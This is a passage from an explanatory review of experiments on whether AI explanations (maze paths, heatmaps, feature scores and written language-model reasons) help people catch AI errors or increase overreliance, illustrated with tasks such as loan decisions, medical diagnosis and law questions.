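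In a small third study, the AI's mistakes were almost impossible to miss. For 16 people, the line stopped where it hit a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue from that point. Those who saw the blue line accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. This shows that people will reject an answer they know to be wrong, but the design is hard to copy in practice because software that can detect where its own path breaks the rules could reject the path without a person's help.

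The fourth study varied pay. Each of its 114 participants earned 1 cent for each hard maze answered correctly in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher, and the line again reduced overreliance.

The table gives the main estimates from these studies, on the scale of the paper's statistical model rather than in percentage points. A positive figure means people accepted more wrong answers in the condition named first.

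| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only vs line, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Answer only vs line, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Answer only vs line, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions vs line, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs line, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1 cent vs 50 cents, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
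| Answer only vs line, hard maze, with bonuses | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

The last study measured how much people valued an explanation. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The study adjusted this lower payment after each choice to find how much pay participants would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for the line explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

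These results support the cost-benefit account. The evidence that explanations help on hard mazes is good, because the studies found this effect twice. It is less clear that explanations help more as mazes get harder, since the estimates for the three maze sizes overlap. People also accepted far fewer wrong answers on easy mazes even without an explanation, so there was less overreliance to reduce.

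A line through a maze is also an unusually good explanation, because it proves the answer. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right. A list of the factors behind a loan refusal doesn't prove that the refusal was right, since every factor can be correct and the applicant might still have repaid. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only in the rare cases where they let people verify the AI's answer efficiently. The studies it reviews include several on lending, pretrial detention and income, in which feature scores gave people no way to verify the answer, and people working with the AI never did better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

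### A person with limited attention

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt model a related idea mathematically. In their model, an explanation changes how good a person thinks the machine is, and so how much checking she wants to do, but it doesn't make checking take less effort.

Suppose the officer wants to know whether an applicant will default. Before any advice, she puts the probability at μ. With probability θ the machine is of high quality and its prediction is right, and otherwise its prediction is no better than a coin toss. Its explanation looks either good or poor, and this matches the machine's true quality with probability ξ. At ξ = 0.5 the explanation tells her nothing, and at ξ = 1 it reveals the quality exactly. If the machine predicts a default and the explanation looks good, the probability that the machine is of high quality becomes

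**ξμθ / (ξμθ + ½(1 − ξ)(1 − θ))**

She can then study the file, but each unit of information costs her λ in attention. It is best for her to stop once her certainty reaches

**e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)**

The more attention costs, the sooner she stops. If the advice alone makes her this certain, she decides without opening the file.

For example, suppose half the applicants would default and θ is 0.6, so the machine is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that attention costs just enough for her to stop at 90% certainty. The model then gives these results, with overreliance and underreliance as shares of all cases:

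| Explanation | Her accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8.75% | 1.25% |
| Weak (ξ = 0.6) | 90% | 8.75% | 1.25% |
| Strong (ξ = 0.9) | 93.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |

With no explanation, she is 80% sure that the machine is right and studies the file until she is 90% sure of her decision. A weak explanation raises her confidence in the machine to about 85% if it looks good and lowers it to about 75% if it looks poor. Both are below 90%, so she still has to study the file until she reaches that level. On average she reads slightly less, so the explanation saves effort without changing her accuracy.

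When a strong explanation looks good, a user is almost 97% sure that the machine's answer is right and accepts it at once. When it looks poor, she is only 57% sure, so she studies the file closely and catches more of the machine's mistakes. With a lower initial opinion of the machine, she also rejects its right answers a little more often.

Boyacı and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. Accuracy and reliance stay the same until ξ reaches a threshold, which is about 0.73 in this example. Above that threshold, overreliance falls while accuracy and underreliance rise.

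Strong explanations can also give people more work. Suppose a deadline makes the officer stop at 82% certainty instead of 90%. Without an explanation, she is already 80% sure and hardly needs to look at the file. With strong explanations, her certainty drops to 57% when the explanation looks poor, and on average she has to take in about three times as much information as she would without one. Boyacı and colleagues find that this extra work can arise when someone short of time faces a complex task and doubts the machine's quality, which is when she most needs help.

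This model assumes that good-looking explanations are more common when the machine is good, and that the person knows how much weight to give them. Given these assumptions, seeing an explanation can't make the person less accurate, so the model can't explain why people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers when they saw one. Before relying on the model's results, a bank would need to check whether its own machine's explanations look worse when the machine is wrong.

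### Hard to solve or hard to judge?

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations helped on easy decisions but not on hard ones. This seems to be the opposite of what the maze studies found.

Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All of them saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If *s* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

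**1 − (s − 0.2) / 0.8**

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% choose the same profession, the score is 0.5. The score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is right.

The researchers measured overreliance on 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66. People accepted more of the AI's mistakes as difficulty rose. On the easiest biographies, those who saw highlights accepted fewer mistakes than those who didn't. The gap closed as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies, those who saw highlights accepted slightly more.

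The evidence for this change is weak. The change was statistically significant for how often people agreed with the AI's wrong answers (p = 0.039) but not for how often they chose the right profession (p = 0.118). The analysis accounted for differences between people but apparently not between biographies. There were only 14 biographies, so a few unusual ones could have produced the pattern.

Even if the pattern is real, it may not conflict with the maze studies, because the two teams defined difficulty differently. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone with enough patience can find its one clear answer. A hard biography takes about as long to read as an easy one, but it fits two professions equally well, and more reading won't show which is right.

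An explanation may help when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out, which would reconcile the results. The table applies this idea to the two experiments. Its descriptions of effort are rough judgments, since neither team directly measured how much effort checking or working out an answer took.

| Task and explanation | Working it out alone | Checking with the explanation | Effect on wrong answers accepted |
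|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, coloured line | Quick | Quick | No detectable change |
| Hard maze, coloured line | Slow | Quick | Fewer |
| Hard maze, written directions | Slow | Slow | No detectable change |
| Clear biography, highlighted words | Quick | Quick | Fewer |
| Ambiguous biography, highlighted words | Uncertain | Uncertain | No reduction |

The idea fits every row except the clear biographies. Highlights add little for anyone who can tell a surgeon from a teacher by reading three sentences, and Zhang and colleagues expected no effect there. Perhaps people who saw only the AI's answer skimmed the text, while a highlight on an irrelevant word made others read it properly. If so, the effort of noticing a problem matters as well as the effort of checking.

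*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* supports this version of the idea, although it studied AI hints instead of explanations. It concludes from a close reading of individual questions that hints help when verifying an answer takes less effort than doubting one's own first response. A hint could meet this condition by pointing to the relevant part of a long text. A plausible wrong suggestion had the opposite effect on tedious questions, because people took it as a shortcut and stopped reasoning carefully.

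The ambiguous biographies suggest that people also need some way to recognise a wrong answer. The mazes met this condition because anyone can see a line cross a wall, but someone who can't tell whether a biography describes a teacher or a professor can't use highlighted words to decide that the AI chose wrongly. Many decisions for which people want AI help are hard in this way. For example, a scan may be no more complicated than the last one but still fit two diagnoses.

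The loan officer's decision is partly like each experiment. If the explanation says that a missed payment counted heavily against the applicant, she can quickly check whether the applicant missed it, which could expose a wrong entry in the file. She has no similar way to check whether an applicant with that record will default, so the explanation helps her catch errors in the data but not in the prediction.

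### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave experts explanations on tasks like those in their normal work. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. In a separate online experiment, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions.

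In both experiments, everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the score. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty (or diseased) cases and the share of sound (or healthy) cases that people classify correctly.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
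|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right AI answers accepted (*g*) | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled (*r*) | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory study, workers with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than workers without them. They took no longer, at about five seconds per image. Their balanced accuracy was slightly above the AI's own 95.6%, and 73% of them individually beat the AI.

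Heatmaps also made the radiologists more accurate, but only because the radiologists accepted more of the AI's right answers. They overruled fewer of its wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues say in their discussion that heatmaps helped experts overrule wrong predictions, but only the factory results support that. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, and the group with heatmaps did better because it raised fewer false alarms.

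Whether the radiologists did better than the AI depends on the measure. The AI's reported scores imply that it was wrong on five of the 50 X-rays, so its ordinary accuracy was 90%, compared with about 79% for radiologists with heatmaps and 71% for those without. They beat the AI on balanced accuracy because they found many more lesions than it did (it found 71.4%), but they also raised many false alarms. Since missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, that may well be a good trade-off.

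The estimates of *r* also come from very few images. The AI was wrong on only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the X-rays, so a different set of mistakes could have given different results.

Explanations may help by making answers easy to check, which would account for the difference between the factory and the clinic. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless board beside each image. A heatmap showed them where to look, and they could compare that spot with the picture to see whether a part was missing. People recruited online, with no factory experience, gained almost as much from the heatmaps as the workers did (6.3 percentage points of balanced accuracy against 7.7), so the workers' expertise was probably not the main reason they improved. The radiologists had no picture to compare against, so although a heatmap could direct them to a shadow, they still had to decide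 whether it was a lesion.

### Explanations that show more than the model's reasons

Seeing similar past cases may help people check an AI's answer more than seeing scores for the model's inputs. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted incomes and classified biographies. Input scores increased overreliance. People relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the right answer.

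The recordings suggest this is because participants overruled the AI when they already had a strong view of the answer, when the explanation gave weight to something they thought irrelevant, or when they had reason to think the AI was unreliable on that kind of case. Seeing that the AI had got a similar case wrong warned them directly that it might be wrong again. The sample was small, though, and most participants had experience with machine learning.

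Examples don't always work better than other kinds of explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which people followed confident but wrong AI advice more often when it came with examples than when it came with feature scores or rules. An example that resembles the present case only on the surface may seem to confirm the AI's answer.

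Replacing a black box with an interpretable model doesn't eliminate overreliance either. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) compared people's decisions with each kind of model, accounting for their prior beliefs, and found that people could also rely too much on interpretable models. The amount of overreliance varied between models that the researchers considered equally interpretable, so a bank can't predict it from the type of model alone.

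### When an explanation also raises trust

An explanation may help people see an AI's mistake but also make them trust the AI more. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. About half also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI, normally 98% accurate, was right only half the time.

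Over the 12 decisions, people changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so they would have done slightly better without the advice.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to harmful changes of answer. Higher perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer harmful changes (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI more transparent also rated it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both of those ratings were associated with more harmful changes (0.428 combined). Overall, higher perceived transparency was therefore associated with more harmful changes (0.173). It was also associated with more helpful changes, to almost the same degree (0.174),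 so people who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more in general.

These figures are weaker evidence about explanations than they may appear. The researchers chose at random who saw SHAP scores, but not who found the AI transparent. People who followed the AI's advice might have rated it as clear and competent afterwards to justify doing so. The correlation between seeing SHAP scores and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200.

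## Do written explanations from language models improve decisions?

A language model can give the loan officer a paragraph of reasons instead of a ranking of factors. People tend to find such paragraphs convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Martens and colleagues in which general users preferred a written account of SHAP scores to the scores alone in 93% of cases. The written accounts also helped people understand how the model reasoned, but they didn't change how often people's decisions matched the model's.

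A convincing explanation may not describe what produced the model's answer. It could still help the officer if it raised her agreement rate, *g*, without lowering her error recovery rate, *r*, or if it helped her notice mistakes.

### Confidence without accuracy

Cohen and colleagues, who ran the law-test experiment mentioned earlier, also measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight options for filling it. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and written explanations in one half of the session, and an image-processing network supplied answers with heatmaps as explanations in the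 other.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy further (p = 0.96). Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation (p = 0.010). These figures combine written explanations with heatmaps, so they don't isolate the effect of the written ones. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time.

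People tended to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they saw its explanations, according to Marusich and colleagues' summary of *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025). An officer who makes this mistake will check the model's answers too little, even if the explanation doesn't change her mind about the current case.

### Visual puzzles and law questions

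In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each and divided them into five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, and those who saw only its answer were right 53.5% of the time. Accuracy was 55.0% when heatmaps were added to the answer, 57.0% with written explanations and 60.5% with the probability the model gave each option. None of these additions improved accuracy significantly over the answer alone.

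In *The Persuasion Paradox*, students who saw written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. The paper's first version concluded that written explanations made people substantially less able to recover from errors on visual tasks. Cohen and colleagues have since withdrawn that claim. The difference in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and they now present it only as a description of their sample.

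The two groups also saw different mistakes. Claude supplied the answers for the group with written explanations, and the image-processing network supplied them for the group with probabilities. For each group, the researchers chose ten puzzles, including four that the group's model got wrong. Claude's mistakes may have been harder to correct than the network's, regardless of whether students saw explanations or probabilities with them.

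Written explanations did much better in the law-test experiment, in which 80 students each answered ten LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and again got six right. Bansal and colleagues had prepared the "expert" explanations for their own LSAT experiment, partly from a commercial study guide.

| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted (*g*) | Errors recovered (*r*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
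| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The accuracy formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 0.725 for the last row, which matches the reported figure. These students scored higher than the 60% they would have got by accepting every AI answer. They also scored 24 percentage points more than students who saw only the AI's answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from recovering from more errors. They still missed more than half of the questions the AI got wrong.

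The gain in accuracy is large, but the evidence on recovery is weaker than it looks, because the paper reports the same test statistic for both and one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The experiment also had no group without AI, so we can't tell how well the students would have done alone.

#### Why the two tasks differ

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit law questions because both consist of words. Someone reading about a visual puzzle has to turn a phrase such as "the inner shape rotates" back into a picture, which takes effort. The researchers also list differences between the models and in the quality of the explanations as possible causes, and concede that their experiments can't separate these causes.

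The probabilities also varied in quality. On the puzzles, the model often spread its probability over several options, so people could tell that its answer was uncertain. On the law questions, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so its stated confidence was little help to students.

Another possible cause is how the researchers prompted the language models. For each puzzle, they asked Claude to explain the option it thought best. For each law question, they asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences about every option, and they showed students its unedited text. Students could therefore read about the right answer even when the model had chosen a wrong one.

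Suppose a reader must decide which option would weaken the claim that a new bus stop increased sales at nearby shops. The AI picks option A, but writes in its note on option C that sales had started rising before the stop opened. The reader may see from this note that C is the better answer. Even a well-written explanation would not help her see this if it gave only reasons for A. The benefit on the law questions may therefore have come partly from comparing the options.

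### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Law questions are unusual because the text contains all the information needed to answer them. Marusich and colleagues tested written explanations on predictions about people, where the available facts leave the outcome uncertain. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a school student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and learned the right answer after each decision.

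A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers made the text appear word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). The increase with moderately persuasive explanations was not quite significant, and extremely persuasive ones seemed to have less effect. These results didn't match the researchers' prediction that more persuasive text would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. The researchers found no evidence that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

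Marusich and colleagues analyzed the AI's right and wrong predictions separately and found that explanations had increased reliance on both. In some groups, reliance on wrong predictions increased more. This comparison was exploratory, but it shows how overreliance can increase while accuracy stays the same. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, accuracy rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points. If acceptance of wrong predictions rises more than acceptance of right ones, that gain can disappear.

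The neutral explanations led people to rely on the AI more even though they weren't written to persuade, so a bank can't avoid the problem just by telling a model to write in a sober style. The explanations were similar in length across the three styles, so the experiment doesn't show whether shorter ones would have had less influence.

#### Advice about used cars

A written explanation can improve accuracy even if it doesn't help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether sellers' prices were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts set the correct answers, and GPT-5.1 was right on 75% of the listings.

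Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed (*g*) | Wrong advice overruled (*r*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
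| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Averaged over both ways of showing the advice, explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, from 69.9% of the time to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy improved with explanations, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.025, one-sided).

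People overruled the AI on 30.5% of all listings, and about two-thirds of those decisions were mistakes. So, as with the fake hotel reviews, anything that made people follow the AI more often was likely to raise their accuracy. All four groups would have done better if they had accepted all of the AI's answers, so a company that wanted only accuracy on this task would have had little reason to involve people.

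The separate assessments gave people misleading reassurance. When the photograph and specification assessments agreed, showing them increased acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but reduced the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect. Agreement was no reason for extra trust, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or not. The same language model had also produced both assessments, so they weren't independent.

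### Reasons for rejecting a project

The loan officer often has to judge questions with no clear right answer, such as whether a business plan is promising. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied decisions like this in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators (72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 students and recent graduates) made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 health projects should advance to the next round.

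Evaluators worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with its recommendation and written reasons. Each evaluator worked under two of these conditions. They passed 68% of projects without AI, 62% with the recommendation alone, and 57% with both the recommendation and reasons.

GPT-4's reasons had no detectable extra effect when it recommended passing a project or when it recommended rejecting one on factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed. Recommendations to reject on these criteria reduced the pass rate by 22.9 percentage points without reasons and by 19.6 points with them.

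When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a project on criteria that called for judgment, such as whether the project was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time, evaluators were more likely to follow the recommendation if it came with reasons. Without AI, evaluators passed 76.3% of these projects. A recommendation alone reduced that share by 20.3 percentage points, and a recommendation with reasons reduced it by 31.8 points (p = 0.006 for the difference). Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

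Lane and colleagues call this an oversight paradox in the later version of their paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). Companies add explanations to strengthen human judgment, but the explanations increase reliance on the AI. More reliance isn't necessarily overreliance, though. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of its applications, and evaluators without AI may have been too lenient. The researchers set the AI's pass mark with that target in mind, so its recommendation to reject a project partly reflected how many projects MIT Solve wanted to keep.

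Some evidence casts doubt on whether the extra reliance helped. In a supplementary analysis, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendations selected projects that outside judges rated higher than those selected by evaluators who had no AI or who also saw its reasons. These ratings are also opinions, though, and the main experiment tested what people decided, not whether they were right.

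Evaluators who clicked more on a project's page were more likely to override a factual rejection if they had seen GPT-4's reasons. They may have looked for the missing evidence and found it, or they may have disagreed from the start and searched for support, so the clicks don't show that reading more carefully caused the overrides.

### Lay people and doctors

Expertise made no clear difference in the project experiment, but it may matter more in medicine. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right on ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of help. The table shows the change in accuracy from unaided decisions, in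 percentage points.

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the four kinds of help, written explanations gave the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. That loss was significantly larger than with an answer alone (p = 0.035), but the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant.

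On these estimates, adding a written explanation to the AI's answer raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong, compared with giving the answer alone. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and missing a melanoma can be far worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from recognising harmless moles.

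The written explanations had an obvious weakness as evidence. An image classifier made each diagnosis, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it. For one harmless but irregular mole that the classifier misdiagnosed as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person could see that this was true but couldn't tell whether the difference was great enough to suggest cancer.

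People also had trouble judging the quality of these explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations helped lay people more than heatmaps or similar photographs did, and the advantage was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated poorly. According to Zewe's MIT report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had explained the advice.

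#### Were the doctors resistant to errors?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task. The doctors saw photographs of skin conditions and listed up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Help from an AI that was right on about 79% of the cases raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points when the AI gave only its answer and 17.7 when it also gave a written explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

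Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protected the doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the work, quotes Xu's explanation that experts can compare an AI's reasons with what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat those reasons as part of the evidence. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

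The comparison with lay people is weaker than it appears, because the doctors' accuracy was already too low to fall much. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI has followed bad advice, but her score for that case stays at zero. The lay people started at 69.7% on a task with only two options, so wrong advice could reduce their accuracy much more.

Xu and colleagues partly addressed the difference between the tasks by giving the doctors' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of students than of doctors were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right (p = 0.037). But someone who ignored the AI could also fit that definition if she couldn't diagnose the cases it got wrong. The larger share among students may therefore reflect weaker diagnostic skill as well as greater willingness to follow advice.

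In the trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to use AI scored lower when the advice they received contained planted errors. This also suggests that medical training does not reliably protect against wrong advice. These doctors could score well on their cases, so wrong advice could lower their scores by a larger amount.

Written explanations may still have helped the dermatology doctors judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.084 without AI and 0.494 with written explanations. Among lay people, confidence matched accuracy less well with written explanations when the AI was wrong. Written explanations can therefore affect confidence differently depending on what readers know, although Marusich and colleagues found no overall change in their study.

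### Can readers test the reasons?

Written explanations seem most likely to help people catch errors when readers can check the claims against something in front of them, and when the truth of those claims affects whether the answer is right. For example, if ChatGPT-5 says that an option in a law question contradicts the passage, a student can reread the passage. If she finds no contradiction, she has a good reason to reconsider the answer.

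The used-car task meets only the first requirement. The researchers told the language model to draw its reasons from the photographs and specifications, which participants could see. A participant might confirm that a car had high mileage and a scratched door but still not know whether the price was reasonable. When predicting whether a student had passed or what an adult earned, participants could also confirm every fact in the explanation without learning the answer.

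With a written explanation, as with feature scores, the loan officer can check the facts against the file but not the prediction. Checking the facts may even make the prediction seem better supported than it is.

The project experiment also fits this account. Evaluators could check the application for evidence of a prototype, and reasons didn't make them more likely to accept a rejection on that ground. Reasons did make them more likely to accept a rejection based on whether a project deserved a reviewer's time, which they had no comparable way to check. But evaluators without AI already agreed with 59% of the factual rejections and only 24% of the others, so reasons had more room to change their minds about the non-factual ones.

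The results for visual puzzles are harder to explain this way. Students had everything they needed on the screen, yet the group with written explanations recovered from few errors. This may be partly because matching words to shapes takes effort, as may also have been true of the written directions in the maze experiments. Students who disproved the explanation also had to find the right answer among seven other options.

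Mishra and colleagues interpret their own results similarly, drawing on *In Search of Verifiability*. None of the experiments with written explanations described here, including theirs, tested this interpretation by varying how easily participants could check the advice. The law questions and visual puzzles differed in how easily students could check the reasons, but also in the models and instructions, and the doctors and lay people had different tasks. The maze experiments came closer to a direct test because they presented the same path as a line or as a list, but no language model wrote those directions.

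## Which ways of presenting advice reduce overreliance?

In the maze experiments, seeing a path as a line helped people catch errors, but reading the same path as a list of directions did not. So a bank that can't change its loan model may still be able to reduce overreliance by changing what the loan officer sees or when she sees it.

Most such changes try to make people warier or make them think for longer, which can also lead them to reject good advice. In a decision with two options, suppose a change raises the error recovery rate by *R* and lowers the agreement rate by *G*. Accuracy improves only if

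**(1 − a)R > aG**

For people's accuracy to improve, *r* has to rise by more than four percentage points for every point that *g* falls if the model is right 80% of the time, and by more than 19 if it is right 95% of the time. A warning that helps people with a weak model can therefore make them less accurate with a strong one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means changing a procedure so that people have to think about a case before they can accept advice on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) took the idea from research on medical decisions and applied it to AI advice in *To trust or to think*. In one version, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the AI's answer, and in a third, they had to click to ask for it.

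All three are based on the idea that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead apply a rule of thumb, such as "the AI is usually right", to every case. A loan officer who has already decided to approve a loan will notice a recommendation to refuse it, and the disagreement gives her a reason to look again.

In an experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with designs that just showed the AI's advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who like effortful thinking, so the method may do little for staff who are least inclined to check the AI's advice.

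Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't always help. In the heart-sound trial, people who answered first did worse in the last block, when the AI was always wrong, than people who saw its advice straight away. A first answer does little to prevent overreliance if people abandon it as soon as the AI disagrees. Answering first also means doing the whole task unaided, which uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

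Partial explanations are a milder form of cognitive forcing, in which the reader has to supply part of the reasoning. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) proposed them as a way to reduce overreliance and ran two studies, one of 264 people finding shortest paths and one of 210 people correcting text. This seems to conflict with the maze studies, in which explanations helped by making checking easier. Both could be right if a partial explanation leaves out a step that is quick to fill in but people would otherwise skip. If the missing step takes as much work as the whole task, people will probably accept the answer without it or ignore the advice.

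### Disclaimers, highlights and implied answers

Bo and colleagues compared three other changes in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A control group saw ordinary advice with reasons. The other groups saw one of these:

- A disclaimer at the end of the advice, reminding them to verify it because the model might lack some of the context.
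- Highlighting on uncertain words. The researchers coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was below about 61%.
- An implied answer. On law questions, the model argued for an option without naming it. On the jars, the advice left out the final calculation.

The table shows how people responded on the law questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The last two columns combine the two rates to show how often people would correctly follow or ignore the advice if they behaved the same way with a weaker or a stronger model.

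| What people saw | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted | Correct choices, 50% of advice good | Correct choices, 90% of advice good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 55.0% | 63.8% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 63.5% | 69.5% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 60.5% | 58.5% |

Highlighting and implied answers both made people significantly more likely to resist bad advice. People also seemed to follow good advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. By these estimates, highlighting does more harm than good when over 56% of the disputed advice is right, and implied answers do when over 70% is right.

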